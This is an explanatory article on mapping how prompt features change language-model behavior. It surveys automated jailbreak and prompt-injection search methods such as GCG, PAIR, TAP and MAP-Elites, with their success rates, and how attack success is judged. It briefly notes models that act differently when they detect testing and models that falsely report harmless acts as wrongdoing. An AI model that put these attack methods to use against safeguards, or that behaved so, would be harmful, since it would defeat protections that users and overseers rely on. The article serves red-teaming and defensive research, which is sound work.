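# Behavioral sensitivity maps of AI models and their use by attackers

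## What a behavioral sensitivity map is and what it saves an attacker

A behavioral sensitivity map is a systematic record of how much each feature of an input, or each combination of features, changes what an AI model does. Most of these models are large language models, which take in text (the prompt) and produce text in reply. The same request can be written with different features, such as its tone, its language, the role the sender claims (a nurse, for example) and the answer format it asks for (such as a single word). To build a map, a researcher sends the model many versions of a request that differ in known features, records the replies, and works out which features changed them.

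Such maps are useful to developers because models react to things that shouldn't matter. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reviews research in which answers changed with the format of a prompt, the order of its examples and the presence of irrelevant text, even though the task stayed the same. If a map shows that changing the language weakens a safeguard, a developer can repair the safeguard, but an attacker can try the same change to get past it.

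The most important failure here is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. A universal jailbreak is a method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that the institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. A sensitivity map is "dual-use" in the sense the report applies to abilities, meaning that it can serve harmful purposes as well as good ones, just as skill at finding flaws in code helps both the person defending a network and the person attacking it.

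### Average effects and interactions

Let Y equal 1 when the model does the thing under study (answers a forbidden request, say) and 0 when it does not. The expected value E[Y] is then the share of tries in which it happens. The average effect of feature j is

E[Y | feature j present] − E[Y | feature j absent]

with the experimenter setting all the other features. That condition does a lot of work. In a log of ordinary conversations, the people who write in Welsh may also ask about different things, and a difference in outcomes could come from either. An experimenter who assigns every feature by coin toss breaks the link. Survey researchers call the quantity the average marginal component effect, and *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) credits it to Hainmueller and colleagues (2014). Its formal definition includes a detail that is easy to miss. The average runs over whatever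 mix of the other features the experimenter chose, so a different mix can give a different number.

The interaction of two features is the part of their joint effect that the separate effects do not explain. Take some invented failure rates for a model that ought to refuse a request:

| | Prompt in English | Prompt in another language |
|---|---|---|
| No claimed role | 2% | 6% |
| Claimed role | 5% | 30% |

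Adding the claimed role to the plain English prompt raises the failure rate by 3 points, and switching to the other language raises it by 4. If these effects simply added up, a prompt with both would fail 9% of the time. It fails 30% of the time, so the interaction is 21 points. The average effect of the claimed role is 13.5 points if half of the test prompts are in the other language and about 5 points if only a tenth are. Both averages are correct, but a reader could not infer the 30% failure rate from either one.

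Interactions like this occur in real models. In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) combined two standing instructions (one stressing accuracy, the other pleasing the user) with four kinds of user pressure, each switched on or off. They ran the 32 combinations on six models with a pool of about 30,000 multiple-choice questions. The study was not about jailbreaks, but one of its outcomes was whether the model accepted a wrong answer the user had suggested. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, pressure to accept the user's version of reality had an average effect near zero (+0.10 in log-odds, a common scale for yes-or-no outcomes), but its interaction with the standing instruction was −0.54. Together, the coefficients imply that this pressure made the model accept the wrong answer more often under the accuracy instruction (+0.64) and less often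 under the pleasing one (−0.43). Anyone who looked only at average effects would have ruled out that feature.

### Sensitivity without failure

A large effect isn't necessarily a fault. When a user switches a prompt to French, the model usually replies in French, which is a very large change in behavior but doesn't need fixing.

For *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) asked twelve models, in more than 60,000 calls, to pick one of five invented hotels with randomized ratings, prices and other details. A top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of recommendation by 31.6 percentage points and a high price lowered it by 30.0, which is roughly what a traveler would want. A line stating that the management replies to reviews had no detectable effect. The audit also found one sensitivity that nobody would want, since being first in the list was worth about $12 a night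 to a hotel, whatever the hotel was like. Even calling that "harm" seems a stretch. Hotels that want to be recommended could still use the results commercially, which is a mild form of the problem that jailbreaks pose.

Baig and colleagues also asked the models for their reasons. The stated reasons only partly matched the measured weights (rank correlations from 0.59 to 0.85), and the models did not mention list position even though it influenced them. So a researcher cannot get a reliable map by asking the model what influences it.

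To turn a map of sensitivity into a map of failures, someone must judge which outcomes are bad, and either refusing or complying can be the failure. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) studies false refusals, where a model declines a harmless task, by varying the user's persona, the phrasing and the required answer format. Language was another plausible cause, but the experiments used only English for reasons of feasibility. Every map has such gaps, since it covers only the features that its builder thought of and was able to vary.

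### Who can build a map

All the studies above needed only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs, which any customer of a commercial model has. White-box access means being able to read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). It lets a researcher map which internal quantities change when a prompt feature changes, then alter those quantities directly and see whether the behavior changes too. Developers have this access to their own models, and everyone has it to open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights.

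The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) reserves "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge of a system, including its training data, and calls everything between that and black-box "gray-box". By that standard, an attacker who downloads an open-weight model without knowing its training data has gray-box access, though many researchers would call it white-box.

A map built from a model's outputs describes behavior directly, but only on the inputs that someone tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, points out that two models can give identical outputs through very different computations, one of which may break on unfamiliar inputs. A map built from activations can expose that difference, but it can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. For example, the survey describes methods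 that trace a prediction back to parts of the input and give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. An attacker who can type a prompt can use a map of outputs, but must be able to read or change activations to use a map of activations directly, unless someone finds a way to turn that map into wording.

### A worked search

How much is a map worth to an attacker? Suppose twelve yes-or-no features describe every prompt that the attacker might send. There are 2¹² = 4,096 settings of those features. Suppose that 41 of them, about 1%, make the model fail, and that a given setting always gives the same result. (Real models vary from one try to the next, which lengthens every search.)

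An attacker who knows nothing tries settings at random, never repeating one. This is equivalent to shuffling all 4,096 settings into a row and trying them in order. The 41 failures divide the 4,055 harmless settings into 42 stretches, each averaging about 96.5 settings. The attacker therefore tries about 96.5 harmless settings on average before hitting a failure. For N settings and K failures, the average number of tries, including the first failure, is (N + 1)/(K + 1), which here is 4,097/42, or about 98.

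Now suppose the attacker has a map showing that the model fails half the time when six of the features take particular values. Fixing those six features leaves 2⁶ = 64 settings, of which 32 fail, so the expected number of tries falls to 65/33, or about 2.

If the map takes 1,000 queries to build, a lone attacker who wants one failure would need about 1,002 queries with the map and 98 with blind search, so they should not build it. If the attacker uses the 1,000 queries to test random settings, about ten will fail, and the first failure will turn up at around the 98th query, long before the map is finished. The other 900 or so queries only show that about eight of the ten failures share the same six feature values, which is useful only to people who are still searching for failures.

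If someone else has built and published the map, an attacker needs only 2 queries instead of 98, a saving of about 96. Once eleven attackers have used the map, they have together saved more queries than it took to build, though none of them would have built it alone.

Unlike an attacker, a defender wants to repair every failure. Finding all 41 by blind search takes 3,999 tries on average, nearly the whole space, and finding just 32 takes about 3,120. With the map, the defender finds 32 after 1,064 queries, including the 1,000 used to build it. The map doesn't help with the other nine, which lie outside the mapped region, so finding them all still requires testing almost everything, though the mapping queries can count toward that full test. The defender also learns that the 32 failures have something in common. One repair may therefore fix them all, provided it addresses the common cause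 and doesn't merely block the 64 settings as worded. The defender gets this benefit whether they built the map or found it published.

I know of no measurement that isolates this saving in a real attack on a frontier model.

The UK AI Security Institute came closest to measuring this saving when it tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests for help with biological misuse. On the earlier system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known vulnerability. On the later one, experts had to develop a new universal jailbreak, which took more than 7 hours. The Institute attributes the 40-fold increase to extra layers of safeguards, but the experts also had no published vulnerability to work from on the later system, and the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

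### When the saving shrinks

A published map helps attackers most when the model is well defended, because blind search is already quick when failures are common. The map saves roughly 1/p − 1/q tries per failure found, where p is the failure rate over all settings and q is the rate in the region the map identifies. If 410 of the 4,096 settings fail instead of 41, blind search takes about 10 tries per failure, and a map of a region where half the settings fail saves about 8 of them. If half of all settings fail, the same map saves nothing. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic, widely accessible jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and an attacker hardly needs a map for those.

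Interactions also shrink the saving by making the map harder to build and easier to misread. In the worked example, if the nine stray failures are evenly spread, the model fails 1.8% of the time with any one of the six important features at its dangerous value and 0.2% of the time without it, an average effect of only 1.6 points. Adding up the six separate effects predicts a failure rate below 6% for the full combination, but the true rate is 50%. An attacker who identified only three of the six features would face 512 settings with about 33 failures, and would need 15 tries instead of 2. If a model fails only when exactly one of two features is present, both average effects are zero and a map made of averages saves nothing.

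Measuring the combinations takes many trials. Twelve features form 66 pairs and 220 triples. Baig and colleagues calculated in advance that their main experiment, with 3,024 choices per model, could reliably detect an effect of 2.26 points for guest rating alone, but only 5.36 points or more for the interaction of rating with number of reviews. Precision grows with the square root of the number of trials, so detecting an interaction of 2.26 points would take between five and six times as many.

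An update to the model can make an old map worse than no map. Suppose the developer repairs the 32 clustered failures, and assume, optimistically, that the update introduces no new ones. Nine failures remain, and blind search now takes about 410 tries. An attacker who trusts the old map wastes 64 tries on settings that no longer fail and then searches the rest, for a total of about 467. Barez and colleagues note more generally that once a model's weights change, behavioral test results describe an earlier snapshot of it. This is one reason rules for reporting flaws often give the developer time to fix them before the public hears of them.

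The exception is a map of an open-weight model, which stays accurate for as long as people keep using the copies they downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute notes that nobody can patch a jailbreak in such a model, because the developer no longer hosts the weights.

A map of one model may also mislead an attacker about another. An and colleagues found that a commanding tone lowered accuracy in OpenAI's GPT-5 and three open-weight Qwen3 models but raised it in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) measured sensitivity word by word and likewise found different patterns across seven models.

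### Spam filters and image classifiers

The idea is older than language models. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studied filters that give every word a weight, positive if typical of spam and negative if typical of legitimate mail, and block a message when the total passes a threshold. A spammer who knows the most negative words can add them to a message until it gets through. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer built a list of such words, which is a sensitivity map, with black-box access to the filter. It first found a message just on the spam side of the threshold, then added dictionary words one at a time and noted which ones got the message through.

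They tested two filters, called naive Bayes and maximum entropy after their statistical methods, both trained on half a million messages that Hotmail users had labeled. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through, and how many test queries it took to find those words.

| How the spammer chose words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public word counts | 112 words (0 queries) | 149 words (0 queries) |
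| Probing for any good words | 59 words (3,083 queries) | 20 words (4,262 queries) |
| Probing for the best words | 29 words (61,982 queries) | 9 words (68,987 queries) |

Whether the probing is worthwhile depends on how much the spammer will use the list. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test emails to get 10 million messages past a filter, but said even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. The same reasoning applies to the 1,000-query map, with eleven attackers instead of one spammer.

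Lowd and Meek found only one effective defense: retraining the filter often. Before retraining, the word lists cut blocked spam by between 63% and nearly 100%, depending on the filter and the list. After they retrained the filters on messages containing the added words, the same lists made almost no difference. Lowd and Meek called these experiments preliminary. The results establish that an old list stops working, but leave open how fast a spammer could compile a new one. Their companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, addressed the general problem of how to learn just enough about a classifier to attack it, without the perfect knowledge that earlier research had assumed.

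A decade later, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, did the white-box version with a neural network that reads handwritten digits. From the network's weights, they calculated how much each output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. They combined these figures into an "adversarial saliency map", which ranks the pixels by how far they push the network toward a wrong answer the attacker chose. Altering the top-ranked pixels produced the chosen wrong digit 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the image on average, or about 32 of its 784 pixels. Each altered image took less than a second to make. The method required the network's architecture and weights, but not its training data.

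Papernot and colleagues also ranked attackers by what they know. They placed the "oracle" attacker, who can only submit inputs and see the results, well below their own white-box attacker, and suggested also specifying how many tries an oracle attacker is allowed. Someone probing a commercial language model through its public interface is an oracle attacker, and a published map replaces tries they would otherwise have to make.

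## Automated red teaming, in which one model searches another for failures

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. In automated red teaming, the attacker is software, usually another language model. The worked search above began with twelve known features, but a real tester has no such list, because a prompt can be any text. A language model can search for failures without one by writing new prompts for as long as the computing budget lasts.

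### An early search with half a million questions

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) set up a loop that later work builds on. Testers had mostly relied on people to write test questions, which limited how many failures they found. In this loop, one language model wrote the questions, the chatbot under test answered them, and a classifier, a smaller model that estimates whether a reply is offensive, scored the answers. The chatbot and the question writer both ran on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, but used different prompts.

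In the simplest version, the question-writing model got a one-line instruction and no feedback. It produced half a million different questions, of which 3.7% (18,444) drew an offensive reply. Three other versions used these failures to produce harder questions. One put failing questions into the prompt as examples, one trained the question-writing model on them, and the last used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for provoking offensive replies. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the same word, because the training had settled on one theme that worked. With a stronger penalty for drifting from its starting point, the model's questions were about as difficult and varied as those written by paid human adversaries.

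Automated red teaming that keeps finding similar failures would be enough for an attacker who needs only one, but a developer would learn less from it because thousands of failures on one theme may all need the same fix.

Mapping a model's sensitivities takes more than a list of its failures. Perez and colleagues sorted the failing questions into 100 clusters by wording and found some patterns in the model's behavior, such as accepting a question's dubious premise. They also traced one offensive joke to the training data, where it appeared 546 times and where a developer could delete it. But the clusters show only what the failures have in common. To know how much a feature raises the risk of failure, a researcher also needs to know how often it appears in questions that don't cause one.

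Another experiment by Perez and colleagues did produce a map. The model that wrote the questions generated templates with a gap for the name of a group of people, along with thousands of names to fill it. The researchers then compared how often the chatbot's replies were offensive when only the group changed. The chatbot was often offensive about white men and rarely about Jains, and they suspected that the cause was its standing prompt, which a developer can rewrite. They had supplied 31 groups as examples, and the model added many that a person might not have thought to check, as well as some useless ones, such as gnomes. A language model can therefore partly make up for the groups a map-builder fails to think of.

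Perez and colleagues recognized that outsiders could run the same automated search against a commercial model. Outsiders need only one success, may look for harms the developer never considered, and can reuse attacks that worked elsewhere. Developers can see the weights and training data, face no limit on queries, and can test before anyone else has access. Publishing a sensitivity map makes the developer's unlimited queries less of an advantage.

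### How a search picks its next try

Later methods use more information to pick the next try, and the kind of information largely determines what a ready-made map would add.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, the method that uses the most information about its target. It requires access to the model's weights. GCG attaches a string of mostly meaningless text to a request and improves the string piece by piece. At each step, the program calculates a gradient to estimate how much each small substitution would raise the probability that the model begins its reply by agreeing. It then tests a batch of the most promising substitutions, keeps the best one and repeats. This is close to what Papernot and colleagues did with pixels, except that the program recalculates its map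 after every change. An attacker who has the weights therefore has little use for a published map of prompt features, since they can compute a more detailed one for their exact prompt.

Nobody outside the company can calculate gradients for a closed commercial model, so Zou and colleagues built strings on small open-weight models and tried them on commercial ones. They tested 388 forbidden requests, counting each as answered if any of several strings worked. The rate was 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2, compared with 1.8%, 8.0% and zero without the strings. Reusing such strings takes only a handful of trials, far fewer than the huge number needed to find them. Running the search for too long made the strings work less well on other models, which suggests that a very detailed map of one model could also be a worse guide to another. Zou and colleagues shared preliminary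 results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and released their code.

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, or PAIR, needs only black-box access. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) had an attacker model write a prompt in ordinary language, read the target's reply and a judge's score, and then revise the prompt. They allowed at most 90 queries per request, compared with about 256,000 in their GCG runs. PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests to GPT-4, with an average of 23.7 queries per success, and on none of the requests to Claude 2.

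A map could save an attacker at most about 23 queries on the GPT-4 requests where PAIR succeeded. It might help more on the 52% where PAIR failed, if it pointed to prompts PAIR never tried. Chao and colleagues also found that many short conversations worked better than a few long ones. This suggests that the starting point matters a good deal, and a map of prompt features mainly supplies starting points.

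*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned PAIR's single chain of revisions into a tree. In its method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker model writes several revisions of each prompt. Before any reach the target, a second model discards those that have strayed from the original request. The program then keeps the highest-scoring survivors for the next round. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries, and PAIR on 44% with 47.1. Removing the branching cut TAP's success rate to 48%. Removing only the discarding step cut it to 72% and raised the average number of queries to 55.4. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on 60% of requests and PAIR on 24%, but TAP used about twice as many queries, so some of its lead may be due to the extra tries.

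A map would help TAP most at the discarding step. The second model checks only whether a prompt still asks for the right thing, and a map could also rule out prompts that ask for it in a way that rarely works.

PAIR and TAP start afresh with every request. Reinforcement learning stores what worked in the attacker's weights, so every past success can influence every later try. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, set out to stop such attackers from repeating themselves, as the one in Perez and colleagues' experiment had. At OpenAI, they first had a model list many different goals, each with its own automatic test of success. They then rewarded the attacker for reaching a goal with tactics unlike the ones it had already tried. The resulting attacks were considerably more varied than those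 of earlier methods and still effective. (Quality-diversity search, covered in the next section, keeps the best example of each kind instead.)

A sensitivity map could provide a list of tactics to vary when training the attacker model. Once trained, the attacker model already contains much of the information that a map would. Nobody can read that information in the model, but anyone with a copy of the model can use it.

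Published work also helps people and programs design new search methods. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designing new attacks did much worse without a library of published methods, even though they had internet access.

### What counts as a success

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behavior, but published rates for the same attack on the same model can differ widely. For GCG against Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zou and colleagues report 56% when the program builds a separate string for each request. Chao and colleagues report 2%, while Mehrotra and colleagues give 54% and credit that figure to Chao and colleagues. The experiments used different requests and judged success differently, and the published numbers don't show how much each difference contributed.

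Judging whether an attack has succeeded is difficult. One early method, which *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) adopted from Zou and colleagues, searches the reply for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts a success if it finds none, even if the reply is pure nonsense. Chao and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 replies, about half of them real jailbreaks. The table gives the error rates for three of the judges. Its last two columns show the success rate that each judge would report, on average, if the true rate were 5% or 50%.

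| Judge | Real jailbreaks missed | Other replies wrongly counted | Reported rate if truth is 5% | Reported rate if truth is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 16% | 23% | 26% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 16% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama Guard (a safety classifier) | 47% | 7% | 9% | 30% |

The calculation uses a formula from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. If α is the true rate, t the share of real successes that the judge catches and f the share of other replies that it wrongly counts, the expected reported rate is

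tα + f(1 − α)

When few attacks succeed, most of the reported "jailbreaks" are harmless replies that the judge misclassified. Well-defended models therefore need the most careful judging. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard as the judge for their main results because they thought it worse to count harmless replies as jailbreaks than to miss real ones, and because anyone can rerun it.

The number of tries matters at least as much. Chouldechova and colleagues, at Microsoft, examined a study that reported 89% success for one attack and 31% for GCG. The study counted the best of 392 replies per request for the first attack, but allowed GCG a single reply. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent forbidden requests, with no jailbreak, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, using settings that made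 its replies more random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in a large earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, though with a somewhat different judge. Claims that a clever attack beats a simple one are therefore weak unless both were allowed the same number of tries, as in the comparison described in the next section.

Some requests are also wrongly labeled as forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests from that earlier comparison that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They found that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two clearly broke no rule.

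Judge errors affect sensitivity maps because every entry in a map of failures is a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a judge's error rates can differ between target models and between attack methods. They could also differ between prompt features. If a judge misreads French replies more often than English ones, the map will show an effect of French that comes from the judge's errors rather than the model's behavior.

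### Petri, an auditing tool that anyone can run

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for running automated tests on any language model. It looks for a wider range of bad behavior than jailbreaks, including deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, and an auditor model acts it out with the target over several turns. A judge model then scores the transcripts, and the tool flags the risky ones for people to read (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

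According to an unofficial summary, learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *Petri*, the auditor can also roll a conversation back and try another direction. This resembles a controlled experiment because everything before the change stays the same. But the auditor changes course in response to what the target does and doesn't assign features at random. Petri's scores can therefore show which models misbehave and in which scenarios, but not how much each feature of a scenario contributed.

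Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 leading models with 111 scenarios. *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source AI safety audit tool* (Holguin, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 misbehaved least often, and that deception was more common in Kimi K2, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some scenarios, a model reported harmless acts as wrongdoing because the surrounding story sounded suspicious. Anthropic called the results preliminary. Because one of its own models ranked near the top, there is good reason to let outsiders rerun the test.

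Anthropic argues that the whole field should have open access to testing tools, partly because possible behaviors are far too many and too complex for researchers to test by hand. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic hoped open release would make this kind of testing standard for all developers. The UK AI Security Institute used a version of Petri before its public release. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the simulations more realistic, because a model that notices it is being tested may behave differently.

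Anthropic had made a similar choice before. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published 38,961 attacks that people had tried on the company's models, because they hoped transparency would help the field agree on norms and technical standards. Petri makes a search easier to run, but it helps an attacker less than a finished map would, because the attacker must still pay for the queries.

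### Results from 2026

OpenAI uses its strongest automated attacker, GPT-Red, only internally. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes it as a system for finding prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a model's input to make the model do something its user didn't ask for. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which the attacker and a varied set of defender models learned at the same time. The attacker earned rewards for causing failures, and the defenders earned them for resisting.

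*GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the attacker still succeeded at a meaningful rate against every model it trained with, and up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train its products. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. A developer with a private map can thus find failures, train the model to fix them, and then search the more resistant model for new ones. *GPT-Red* acknowledges that people may still find kinds of attack that the system did not explore.

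*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which tested three Anthropic models with automated attacks, gives a less reassuring picture of current defenses. It counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, confirmed it. Tree search, the approach that TAP introduced in 2023, was the most successful family of attacks. It worked on 8.8% of the forbidden goals for Fable 5.1, 8.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5. Across all the attacks, each model produced between 620 and 1,315 confirmed harmful replies, all found without a human expert.

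It is tempting to set these figures beside TAP's 84% on GPT-4 Turbo and conclude that models have become about ten times safer. They probably are harder to break, but the requests and the judges were different, and a four-of-five rule is stricter than a single judge. What the rates do suggest is that a map has become more valuable to attackers, since blind search is slowest when failures are rare. (The cost of breaking current models comes up again under the reporting of flaws.)

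### Testing the model but not the system

Some critics think this line of work tests too narrowly. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red teaming to Prussian war games and Cold War simulations, where its purpose was to challenge a plan's assumptions. In their view, AI companies have reduced it to hunting for flaws in a finished model. They argue that many failures come from how models, users and surroundings interact, and that some start before anyone writes code. They think a red team should first ask whether a problem needs AI at all, and should stay involved until the system is retired. Without a process for fixing what it finds, they say, the exercise is merely performative. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) makes the related point that red teaming reassures the public, governments and investors about products that companies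 want to release.

The evidence on filters supports the critics' technical point. Mehrotra and colleagues repeated their tests on GPT-4 Turbo with Llama Guard screening its answers. PAIR's success rate fell from 44% to 22%, but TAP's fell only from 84% to 80%, though TAP needed about 50% more queries than it had without the filter. A map of the model alone could not have predicted that the filter would affect the two attacks so differently.

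Developers can reply that they now attack larger systems as well. OpenAI trained an automated attacker against a complete browser agent, a model that operates a web browser for its user. It also set GPT-Red to steal data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios. GPT-Red could choose which scenario to try next and apply lessons from one to another, so in effect it built a rough map. Majumdar and colleagues propose testing both the model and the larger system.

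This reply answers the complaint about software better than the complaint about organizations. An automated attacker can test a model together with its filters and tools, but those tests can't show whether a company fixes the failures they uncover or whether it should have built the product.

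## A grid map of failures in three language models

Most of the searches above look for the strongest attack on one request. Quality-diversity search instead keeps the best example it finds of each of many kinds of input, and these examples can be laid out on a grid to form a map. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) published such maps for three language models in *Manifold of Failure*. Two of the models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, are open-weight. The third, GPT-5-Mini, is a commercial OpenAI model to which the researchers had only black-box access.

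### How the search fills the grid

The search method, MAP-Elites, dates from 2015. The grid has two axes, each running from 0 to 1. One measures how indirect a request is, from a plain demand to a metaphor or hypothetical story. The other measures how much authority the prompt claims, from none to an administrator's. Munshi and colleagues divided each axis into 25 intervals, giving 625 cells.

1. The program sends 100 starting prompts to the target model, scores the replies for harm, and files each prompt in its cell.
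2. It picks a filled cell at random and alters the prompt stored there. Half of the time it pushes the prompt along one of the two axes. Otherwise it paraphrases the prompt, swaps some nouns, adds an adversarial string or blends in another stored prompt.
3. It sends the new prompt to the target, scores the reply, and works out which cell the new prompt belongs in.
4. If that cell is empty, the new prompt takes it. If not, the program keeps whichever prompt drew the more harmful reply and discards the other.
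5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has done 15,000 iterations.

A cell therefore always holds the worst failure found so far for that combination of indirectness and authority.

The harm score is called Alignment Deviation. Two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rate each reply from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, which range from violence and self-harm to fraud, malware and misinformation. For a prompt p, the score is the highest of the ten ratings:

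Q(p) = max over categories c of JudgeScore_c(p)

A reply rated 0.8 for fraud and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. Munshi and colleagues count a cell as failing if its score is above 0.5. When they replaced the ten categories with a single toxicity score, the search found 288 failing cells on Llama-3-8B instead of 370. Toxicity classifiers tend to miss harmful content written in a calm or technical tone.

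### What the search found, and what an attacker could use

The table compares MAP-Elites with random prompts scored in the same way, both with a budget of 15,000.

| Target model | Cells filled by MAP-Elites | Of these, failing | Highest score | Cells filled by random prompts | Of these, failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 1.00 | 33 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 1.00 | 5 | 3 |
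| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0.50 | 31 | 0 |

An attacker who needs one failure would gain almost nothing from the map of Llama-3-8B, because the model failed in nearly every area searched and even random search reached the maximum score of 1.0. GPT-5-Mini's map covers 72% of the grid and shows no failures.

The map of GPT-OSS-20B could be more useful to an attacker. Random prompts found three failing cells and MAP-Elites found 146, many of them clustered among fairly direct requests. An attacker could start in that cluster instead of anywhere on the grid. How many tries this would save depends on how often prompts in the cluster make the model fail, which the map doesn't show.

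Munshi and colleagues also mapped five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large 3, with only 3,000 queries each. All five reached scores of at least 0.97 and averaged between 71 and 146 failing cells, so GPT-5-Mini's clean map is the exception. Twenty-eight cells failed on all five models, which might give an attacker a starting point on a sixth. But part of that overlap could come from the search itself, if it tends to fill the same cells whatever the target.

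### Why failing cells are not a failure rate

Each cell keeps only its worst result, so the 94% in the first row of the table does not mean that Llama-3-8B fails 94% of the time. A cell's score is a poor guide to the result of a typical attempt.

If 15,000 tries were spread evenly over 394 cells, each cell would get about 38. If only 7% of the prompts in each cell caused a failure, and the tries were independent, the chance of at least one failure in a cell would be 1 − 0.93³⁸, or about 94%. That is almost exactly the share of filled cells that failed on Llama-3-8B. The model's true failure rate may well be much higher than 7%, but the map doesn't show whether it is.

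Other features of the search have the same effect. It creates new prompts by varying stored ones, which are the worst it has found so far. Munshi and colleagues also set the target models to vary their replies, so a stored failure might not recur if someone sent the same prompt again. The 94% figure excludes empty cells. Of all 625 cells, 59% failed. The published settings include a minimum score of 0.05 for empty cells, which appears to mean that a prompt with a completely harmless result cannot fill one. If so, some of the empty cells are places where the model behaved well.

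*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) measured the gap directly. Mitra ran a MAP-Elites search on four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models, using a grid of attack strategy, text encoding and type of harm. The search started from 400 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, which Mitra also sent to each model unchanged.

| Model | Plain requests that succeeded | Stored prompts that succeeded after the search |
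|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 5.2% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 5.2% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 11.3% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 4.6% | 12.3% |

The stored prompts succeeded roughly three to four times as often as the plain ones. Even the plain prompts' success rate overstates how often an ordinary user would see a failure, since every plain prompt asks for something harmful.

The number of failing cells doesn't equal the number of separate weaknesses. The 370 failing cells on Llama-3-8B could come from a handful of underlying faults. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) compared several ways of sorting prompts into groups during a search, testing each in ten runs of 2,000 evaluations. Keeping more groups did not reliably make the strongest prompts more varied in meaning.

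### Doubts about the scores

Language models produce nearly every number in these maps. GPT-5-Mini places each prompt on the two axes and writes many of the new prompts, and in one of the three experiments it is also the model being tested. If it misjudges a prompt's claimed authority, any failure from that prompt appears in the wrong cell.

Using two judges from different companies is better than using one, but perhaps not by much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, from Apple, tested nine models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Because the models made the same mistakes, together they gave about as much information as two independent judges. Judging harm is a different task, but there is no obvious reason to expect the judges' errors to be more independent.

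Munshi and colleagues tried five search methods on GPT-5-Mini, and the highest score was exactly 0.50 for every one. They suggest that the model has a qualitatively stronger alignment mechanism. A simpler explanation is the scoring formula, which gives equal weight to the judges' votes (safe or unsafe) and to the average of the probabilities they report. If neither judge votes "unsafe", the votes contribute nothing and the score cannot exceed 0.50.

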